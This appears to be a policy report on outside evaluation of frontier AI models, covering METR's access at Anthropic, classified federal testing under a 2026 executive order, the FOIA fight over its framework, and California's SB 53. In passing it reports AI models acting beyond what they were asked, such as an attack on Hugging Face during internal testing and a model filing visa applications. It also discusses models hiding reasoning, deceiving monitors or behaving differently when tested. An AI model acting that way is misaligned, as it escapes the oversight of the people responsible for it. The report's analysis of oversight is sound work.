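Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

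When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this access in September, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The blunt October review suggests that these ties haven't made METR timid. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the six reviewers have their excellent access only with Anthropic's permission.

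### If the defense ties vanished

If the companies gave up all their defense work and the government stopped classifying test results, private evaluators of commercial models would probably notice little change. Release schedules would be just as tight, training methods would be just as valuable to competitors, and METR would still depend on invitations.

Defense work doesn't make deep access impossible. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all held Pentagon contracts from 2025, and all three took part in a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Meta, which wasn't among the four companies with those contracts, also took part. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts months after it had agreed to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

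Four companies are a small sample, though, and the evidence is biased because outsiders publish reports about the investigations that companies allow. If a company turned a reviewer away because of a classified project, there might be no report, and perhaps no public explanation.

Without the defense ties, outside reviewers would certainly regain some access and information. They could ask to test models that developers had adapted for classified work, and officials could release test results they now keep secret. The hold on UK AISI's access is another loss that commercial secrecy doesn't explain. These losses mainly affect government testers and anyone who wants to check a military model. For a private group that reviews commercial models, the developer's own choices matter more.

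However, a company's own choices about what to withhold are easier to reverse than classification. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but not over its new team's risk analysis, and it needed no one's permission to make that change. If the withheld monitoring examples had been classified, Anthropic couldn't have shown them to uncleared reviewers even if it wanted to. Defense secrecy probably explains only a small part of what private reviewers can't see today, but if it spread to incident records and monitoring data, companies could no longer decide on their own to share them with those reviewers.

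### What a reviewer needs most

This ranking is a judgment based on what changed reviewers' minds in the cases above. A reviewer looking only for hacking ability would rank the model itself first.

| Rank | Information | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete incident records, with the model's actions and reasoning | Reconstruct what happened, and find cases the developer missed |
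| 2 | Details of safeguards and monitoring, including their failures | Judge whether the developer would notice a dangerous model |
| 3 | The unreleased model with safeguards reduced, and enough time to use it | Look for abilities that the public version hides |
| 4 | The model's internal computations, on the developer's computers | Check whether good behavior depends on the model noticing the test |
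| 5 | The developer's test questions, methods and full results | Repeat the tests and find their blind spots |
| 6 | Training methods and data | Work out why a problem arose and whether it will return |
| 7 | Test scores and published summaries | Decide what to examine next |
| 8 | Working exploits for other people's systems | Confirm that a claimed attack is real, which a few specialists can do for everyone |
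| 9 | A copy of the weights to take away | Very little that access on the developer's computers wouldn't allow |

Reviewers most need incident records and safety procedures, which were near the bottom of the earlier ranking by harm. Weights and exploits were at the top of that ranking, but reviewers need them least. A developer can therefore give reviewers much of what they most need without handing over what a thief would most want.

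The two rankings conflict more over safeguards, because a list of what the monitoring misses is useful to both a reviewer and an attacker. Anthropic handled this by showing the examples only to METR. Training methods are another difficult case, but reviewers often need one fact rather than the full method. For example, they may ask the yes-or-no question of whether a developer trained a model on its written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

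## Classified federal testing since June 2026

METR could publish its findings at Anthropic because Anthropic allowed it. Federal officials have had their own program for testing the same companies' models since June 2026, but outsiders know far less about what it has found. The president's order is public, and officials have said a little about how they apply it. Most other information comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

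### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the Federal Register published on June 5, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to write a set of rules and build a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' hacking ability. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others before deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's score.

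The rules form a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners

An earlier plan would have given officials 90 days, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. While officials have a model, they must follow rules on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these rules, but they could limit what officials tell the public about a model even if none of the information is classified.

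The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the "benchmarking process", and does not apply it to the voluntary framework. Officials could still choose to classify any part of the framework that meets the ordinary legal conditions.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Around the time of the order, the White House went further, saying in a social media post that it did not conduct oversight of AI models at all because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, 2026). But the licensing provision limits only what officials do under section 3. Other laws may still let them stop a release, and they used one ten days after the order.

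### CAISI's reports

The order gives CAISI no part in running the new test. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies that those running the test must consult. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported the pause in CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction to pause, and that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. It also reports that some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

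The reported motive was fear that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold a detailed account of what Mythos can do, but a weak one for withholding a report on a Chinese model that anyone can already download. CAISI had published several such reports. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) reminded the White House that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing and asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible".

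Officials could easily stop the reports because CAISI's agreements with developers didn't require any. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests, and they didn't cover other frontier developers.

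### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both worldwide. The directive depended on users' nationality, which a company can't reliably check online, and that is probably why Americans lost access too. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the group's lawsuit over the framework, BIS had never before used this authority to control access to a model.

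Mythos 5 became available again first to a limited set of trusted partners. Officials listed about 100 of them in an unpublished annex, according to the *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), which the editor of Tech Policy Press wrote in support of the same lawsuit. BIS lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

Much of this account comes from one side in a court case, but the basic event isn't in doubt. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. Joining the framework is voluntary, but developers now know the administration can take a model off the market in an afternoon. The Mondaq note similarly said that participation might prove close to mandatory, because a company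 that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

OpenAI's case left even less of a public record. In late June, the company agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted, but officials issued no public order. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models. Developers had previously made these choices themselves, Anthropic through a program called Project Glasswing and OpenAI through one called Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't give approvals for private companies' AI releases.

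### The framework

On August 3 an official announced that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4 officials previewed it for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Protect Democracy's memorandum collects the details that they gave to Axios:

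- A covered model is a closed system with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define either part of this.
- Officials from several parts of the administration review the model over 30 days.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, which logs all access to it.
- The developer's own employees have restricted access during the review.

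If the last detail is right, it makes safety testing harder. A developer's own staff, and any private evaluators it invites, do much of their testing in the weeks before release. A rule that locks them out might prevent a leak, but it could also cut short the search for problems that the NSA isn't looking for. Outsiders can't tell how strict the rule is without seeing the text.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal report on the August 4 meeting, cites sources who said officials were considering whether to include them later but gave no reason for the exemption. One practical reason is that giving a select few early access makes little sense when anyone will soon be able to copy the model's weights. Washington also can't make a Chinese developer submit to review. Yet the case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models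 because nobody can withdraw them afterward, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when BIS decided it was too risky to leave in foreign hands.

Mitchell's report also gives the fullest account of the administration's reasons for keeping the framework private, though again secondhand. Defenders cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Some executives complained that officials had given them little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework that would change along with the technology. Changes to the document are a reason to publish new versions, as agencies do with most rules, and the companies that had seen the framework would presumably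 have to follow each version while it was in effect.

On September 9, about 28 organizations made a similar argument in a letter to the president led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ARI 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They conceded that officials might have to withhold some portions for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also pointed out that Congress was being asked to write AI laws without having seen the rules already in use.

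### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy had by then gone to court. On August 7 Protect Democracy (2026) filed FOIA requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the full text of the framework and for records identifying the companies involved and the framework's legal basis. It requested the same for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had launched in July for government and industry to find and fix software flaws together.

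ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that OSTP said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. BIS and the Treasury hadn't acknowledged the requests by September 1, when the group sued and asked for an injunction to speed up the process. It argued that the records would quickly lose their value because developers release new models every few weeks, and each one might go through a review that outsiders couldn't examine.

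In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the process for granting early access. It did not seek the classified benchmark or the threshold.

In mid-September OSTP released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, posted images of the first 20 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). They were almost entirely gray, and he could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions that around the same time Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government.

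The answer came on October 30. Writing for all four defendants, ONCD withheld every record it had found, 30 in all, and stated that it couldn't reasonably separate out any part for release. It attached a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing what is in it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
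- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages totaling 46 pages, dated June 25 to September 17, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release

The first message naming partners went out five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could get early access to a model before they had finished writing the rules. The White House official's July denial to CNBC may still have been literally true, because approving a model's recipients isn't the same as approving its release. But a developer that could supply only approved recipients had lost much of its choice. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, and the government's only record on legal authority was a draft written nine days before the president signed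 the final order.

### The exemptions

FOIA has nine exemptions, and the government relied on four of them.

| Exemption | What it protects | Records that officials withheld under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The framework and the partner messages |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps from the public | The framework and the partner messages |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The partner messages |
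| 5 | Internal deliberations and privileged communications | The framework and the draft order |

Exemption 1 is the most surprising. The federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025) held that it covers information that meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526 and that officials have properly classified. But when a White House official said in August that unclassified material needn't be broadcast, Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework wasn't classified.

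The official may have spoken imprecisely, or one passage, such as the hacking threshold, may have been classified all along. Officials might also have classified the document after the request arrived, which Executive Order 13526 allows only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" doesn't quite match the wording of any of the three classification levels, so it doesn't show which level applies. If the framework was classified in August, the executives who saw it should also have had clearances, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

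For Exemption 3, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law shields technical information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government, so that competitors and hackers can't obtain it through FOIA. It might well cover a developer's report of a software flaw. It is a weaker fit for rules that officials wrote themselves, unless those rules contain such technical information.

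The government's strongest argument is under Exemption 4. It said it took the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard business secret. A public list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help thieves choose targets. Outsiders had already used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April. These reasons support withholding the partners' names, but they don't justify withholding the criteria for choosing them.

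Exemption 5 covers several privileges, including the deliberative process privilege, which protects drafts and advice that come before a decision so that officials can argue frankly. The draft order easily qualifies, and attorney-client privilege may protect the legal advice in it. It is harder to call a finished framework deliberation, especially after officials had previewed it for outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind were "textbook public records".

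The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. The Department of Homeland Security had earlier relied on this privilege in *Council on American-Islamic Relations v. US Citizenship and Immigration Services* to withhold an entire report that agencies had prepared under a 2017 executive order on vetting travelers. Hammond argued that ONCD and the agencies running the program don't have executive privilege. The government's claim is stronger if the framework went to the president or his close advisers for a decision, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

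A judge could resolve much of this by reading the 60 pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions as of November 6.

### Britain's testers

Developers had usually let UK AISI test new models before release, but on September 24 Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

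Anthropic had already kept one model from the institute. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes the company's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

A senior administration official gave Politico two explanations: the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received a new model, and the developers were American companies. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, officials hadn't published the policy, and outsiders learned of it from a leak.

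The security argument has some merit, because if a new model can find flaws in federal networks, every extra organization that has it before the repairs are finished adds a little risk. But UK AISI is one of the few bodies outside Washington with the staff and classified knowledge to notice a mistake in an American test. If it has to wait for access, its findings may come too late to affect the decision to release, even though its testers can use the model like any other customer once it is on sale.

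The hold seems to have been short. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times, but got no immediate response from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. The main evidence that the hold ended is therefore a newspaper report, and officials could presumably reimpose it with another private request.

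### What federal testers can learn

The program's defenders can fairly say that it gives government testers much that private evaluators lack. Testers can have an unreleased model for up to 30 days, several times as long as Apollo and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The NSA also knows how foreign hackers work and where American networks are weak, so it can test a model against realistic targets. Because the questions are secret, developers can't train a model to pass them, deliberately or by accident, which is how public tests often lose their value.

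Officials can also act on what they find without announcing it. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A water utility with no cleared staff might therefore get help finding its vulnerable pump controllers without seeing the classified report. GOLD EAGLE could also help by passing on software fixes. News reports in August raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of the clearinghouse and the funding of its main technology system, so it is uncertain how much help has reached such places.

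The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding both sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become a target. It also expected that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results, the training secrets that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

### What a hacking test leaves out

The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities." It doesn't cover help with biological weapons, or whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it notices a test. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy, from making AI systems behave well to protecting against attacks. The framework's definition sounds broader as Axios' sources described it, covering any advanced capability that could threaten national security. Without the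 framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether officials also test for biological risks or whether the sources were summarizing.

Timing also limits the review. The 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, which would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing. A developer may ask the government about a model still under development, but the order doesn't require it to.

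*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The incident led to the first action by a new federal AI task force, which said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The danger in such incidents is that a model does something nobody asked it to do. A benchmark of hacking ability could miss this and rate the model as harmless, because filing a form takes no special skill.

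The hacking test is still useful despite these limits, because hacking was the most urgent worry in June and a test's reliability matters more than its breadth. But customers, investors and state lawmakers may mistake "the government tested it" for a general verdict on safety. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo look for many of the problems that the NSA's benchmark omits, so federal testing can't yet replace them.

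### What outsiders can't check

The following table sets what is public about the program beside what remains hidden.

| Question | What the public knows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA director decides, based on hacking ability | The threshold and the list of models |
| Are the tests any good? | Officials share results "as appropriate" | The questions, the scores and any mistakes |
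| Who gets a model early? | Officials sent AI labs 28 messages about partners | The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them |
| What does a developer agree to? | The order's outline, plus details from unnamed sources | The seven-page text |
| What law allows it? | The order refers in general terms to the Constitution and federal law | Any more specific legal basis |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the threshold and the test questions, since revealing them could show adversaries what the NSA can detect and let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. But Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI, argued in August for public, standardized testing tools. In Hendrix's summary, Taylor holds that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk of showing them to adversaries.

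The case for hiding the other items is much weaker. Knowing a developer's duties under the framework, or the law that officials rely on, wouldn't help anyone break into a network. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, didn't even name the participating companies when he spoke in August, Nextgov/FCW reported. Hendrix told the court that Tech Policy Press had covered classified programs before, but never one in which a few private companies knew the details of unclassified rules that everyone else had to guess at. His reporters wanted to find out whether officials had favored insiders or donors in granting access. He didn't allege that they had, but he complained that journalists had no way to find out, which also means that honest officials can't clear themselves.

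Officials have since shown some interest in bringing in outsiders. On December 3 the task force's chairs and AI company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. These auditors may be able to examine much that the NSA's benchmark doesn't measure, but those without a clearance still couldn't see the benchmark or a model's score on it.

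## What secrecy leaves of California's SB 53 and similar laws

A state can't open the NSA's benchmark to outside scrutiny, but it can impose legal duties on developers. California was the first state to do so for catastrophic risks, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Defense work could weaken the act in several places, most of all through one sentence near its end.

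### Five duties and who sees the results

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model above the line of 10^26 operations, and they and their affiliates took in more than $500 million the previous year. Such a company must:

- publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models
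- publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
- report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury
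- let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company

Smaller companies above the computing line owe a shorter transparency report, the incident reports and most of the whistleblower protections.

"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

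The public sees only the frameworks and the transparency reports. The act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist who asks for the file on a particular incident can expect a refusal even if the developer has never worked for the Pentagon. From January 2027, OES must give the Legislature a yearly report with anonymized totals, omitting anything that would compromise national security.

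As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, the act also sets no particular standards for the published documents. Companies largely decide what they contain. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that dangerous technology calls for verified compliance, but that the act provides only "disclosure of intent." A July 2025 draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped the requirement.

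### Redactions, exclusions and federal substitutes

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer decides what is necessary. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. But it must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If a contract's existence is classified, the developer could leave out even a note that a passage concerns defense work, because the note could reveal too much.

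This clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, not the internal-use summaries or incident reports that go to OES in confidence. A developer that wants to withhold something from those needs another legal ground. Federal law provides one for classified facts, but a developer has none for facts that would merely embarrass a defense customer, unless a contract supplies one.

In practice, a company may rarely need to redact. The transparency report calls for summaries, and if a summary never mentions a fact, the company has no redaction to describe and no unredacted version to keep. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible mark for readers to ask about.

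The second opening is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Air Force lawfully used a model to plan a strike that killed 60 people, the deaths would fall outside the definition. The exclusion is narrower than it first looks, though. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
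- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, only the second and fourth depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity. The third covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so it would still apply if a military model escaped control and injured a technician, even during a lawful exercise.

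The definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party for use, but not when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to CAISI or the NSA for testing therefore doesn't trigger a transparency report, but giving it to trusted partners to find flaws in their own networks probably does, because those partners are using it. A developer could have to publish a report on a covered frontier model weeks before the model goes on sale to the public.

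Finally, OES may let developers satisfy the incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be about as strict as California's or stricter, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also break state law, but the federal government might hold the evidence. OES would have trouble designating the unpublished federal framework, since it would have to show that the framework is strict enough when outsiders can't read it.

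### The sentence about federal contracts

Under Section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal body. The next subsection says the act is subject to federal law, as every state statute must be. The contract exemption goes further than the Constitution requires, because contract terms aren't necessarily federal law. An agency and a developer can write them without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or a classification decision.

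The defense disclosure clause is an example of how this could work. It bars developers from releasing information to outsiders without approval, and OES counts as an outsider. If the contracting officer refuses to approve an incident report, the developer can't comply with both the contract and the state's rule, and the contract prevails.

A developer that hasn't asked for approval has a weaker claim to the exception, because it could still comply with both the contract and the act by asking, so the two don't yet "strictly" conflict. Courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which also favors a narrow reading of the exception. A conflict cancels the duty only to the extent necessary, so a contract that bars publication of mission data doesn't excuse a company from reporting an accident in its own laboratory.

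The wording covers only contracts between the government and a frontier developer, but many developers sell to agencies through cloud companies or other defense contractors. A subcontract with one of those firms isn't a contract with a federal body, even if it repeats the Pentagon's restrictions word for word. A developer with only a subcontract would have to rely on classification or another federal rule instead.

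The contract clause may be the largest gap in SB 53, because the federal agency and the developer, the two parties who might want secrecy, can write the terms themselves. A term barring all reports to state officials would be a blunt way to use the clause, and a court might refuse to honor such a term if it served no federal purpose. The federal framework for covered models could raise the same issue. If its terms bind the government and developers as a contract would, they might displace parts of SB 53, and California can't check whether they do without seeing them.

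### A model for one defense agency

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 x 10^26 operations and supplies it only to a defense agency. The act has no exemption for military models, so it covers this one as a frontier model. That would still be true if the developer had used 2.9 x 10^26 of those operations to train a commercial model and only 0.1 x 10^26 to tune it for the agency, because the act counts both.

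| Duty | What the company owes | What it may withhold | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published framework that applies to all its frontier models, including this one; it needn't name the model | Passages that would harm national security or break federal law | The attorney general |
| Transparency report | A public report by the day of delivery | Possibly nearly every line, or the whole report if the contract forbids publication | The attorney general, who must first learn that the model exists |
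| Internal-use summary | A confidential summary to OES, if the company uses the model itself and assesses the risk | Classified facts, and whatever the contract strictly bars | The attorney general, perhaps after OES notices a gap |
| Incident report | A short statement to OES within 15 days | The same | The attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation, a notice of rights and an anonymous channel | Classified facts, from anyone not authorized to receive them | The employee, in court |

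The company might try to avoid the transparency report by arguing that it supplied a prototype mainly for development. That argument could work during a trial of the model, but it would be hard to maintain once the agency's staff used the model for their daily work.

The incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A careful company could often write this without classified detail. Meeting the 15-day deadline is harder, because the disclosure clause's ten business days take up two weeks. A company that applied on the day it discovered the incident would have about a day left to file the report. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers is more flexible, because the company may tell any appropriate authority, including a federal one with cleared staff.

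On a classified network, the agency's staff see the logs, and the developer may not learn of an incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so without that discovery it doesn't start.

The duty to keep unredacted text for five years could also fail. A contractor may normally keep classified material for only two years after the work ends, and that federal rule overrides the state requirement. By the time the attorney general asked for the unredacted text, the company might lawfully have returned or destroyed it.

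Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. If the attorney general sued, the company could ask to move the case to federal court by arguing that it was acting for a federal agency.

A company can't easily use secrecy to escape SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company tells the public that it puts all its models through a certain test, it can't quietly exempt a military model. But it can stay silent about the military model or write "all our commercial models".

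### Clearances for state officials

California officials can get security clearances. President Obama's 2010 Executive Order 13549 set up a program for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector staff. A federal agency must sponsor each official, and access normally stops at Secret unless the sponsor finds a specific need for more. A governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement can get access without a background investigation, but can't pass that access on to aides. OES already has experience with this kind of sharing because it helps run the State Threat Assessment Center, where state and federal staff share intelligence about terrorism and other dangers.

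A clearance still wouldn't entitle anyone to a particular report. The agency holding the report on our defense model would have to agree that a California official needed it, and it might say that overseeing military models is a federal job. The state's best case would be emergency planning, since an official who has to prepare hospitals or water utilities for an AI-enabled attack has an obvious use for a classified warning about one.

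The official could share the warning with cleared colleagues who needed it, plan for the danger and press the federal agency for a version she could release. But she couldn't put the warning in the annual report to the Legislature or show it to an uncleared lawyer who was deciding whether to sue. A lawsuit for penalties normally needs evidence that a judge and the defendant can discuss in open court.

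Clearances could even complicate enforcement. If a cleared official read in a classified report that a model had deceived its monitors, and the attorney general then demanded the company's records of it, the company might claim that the request itself revealed classified information. California could reduce this risk by keeping two separate teams. One would read classified reports to prepare for emergencies. The other would investigate companies using only unclassified evidence, so it would know less but could publish its findings.

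### Employees who know classified facts

SB 53's whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers only employees, so outside evaluators can't rely on it. Employees outside this group are still protected by California's general whistleblower law.

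Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The whistleblower section doesn't protect leaks to the press.

Now suppose she works on the defense model and finds, in Secret test records, that the model hides its actions from the company's monitors. She can tell a manager who has the right clearance and a need to know. She can also go to a cleared federal inspector general, and for intelligence work the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a way to reach the congressional intelligence committees. These reports can comply with federal secrecy rules and also qualify for protection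 under SB 53, which forbids the company to punish her for them.

An employee with a clearance who gives Secret facts to an uncleared lawyer in the California attorney general's office could face federal prosecution. SB 53 would forbid her company to retaliate, but a state law can't authorize what a federal law makes a crime. The act also doesn't cancel her nondisclosure agreement, because it bars developers from making contracts that gag their employees, and people with clearances sign that agreement with the United States.

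She might give the attorney general an unclassified outline, for example by saying that the company hasn't followed its published framework on one project. That could justify a subpoena, but she would have to judge, at her own legal risk, which facts are safe to mention.

SB 53 gives an employee with a security clearance less job protection than it appears to. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if a federal agency withdrew her clearance, the company could point out that she could no longer do classified work. SB 53 governs developers and gives her no claim against the agency, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

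### The act in practice during 2026

Developers have complied with the most visible duty, publishing a framework. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate one for SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. Such gaps can occur without any national security redaction.

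The first public dispute came in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Only the attorney general could take the accusation to court.

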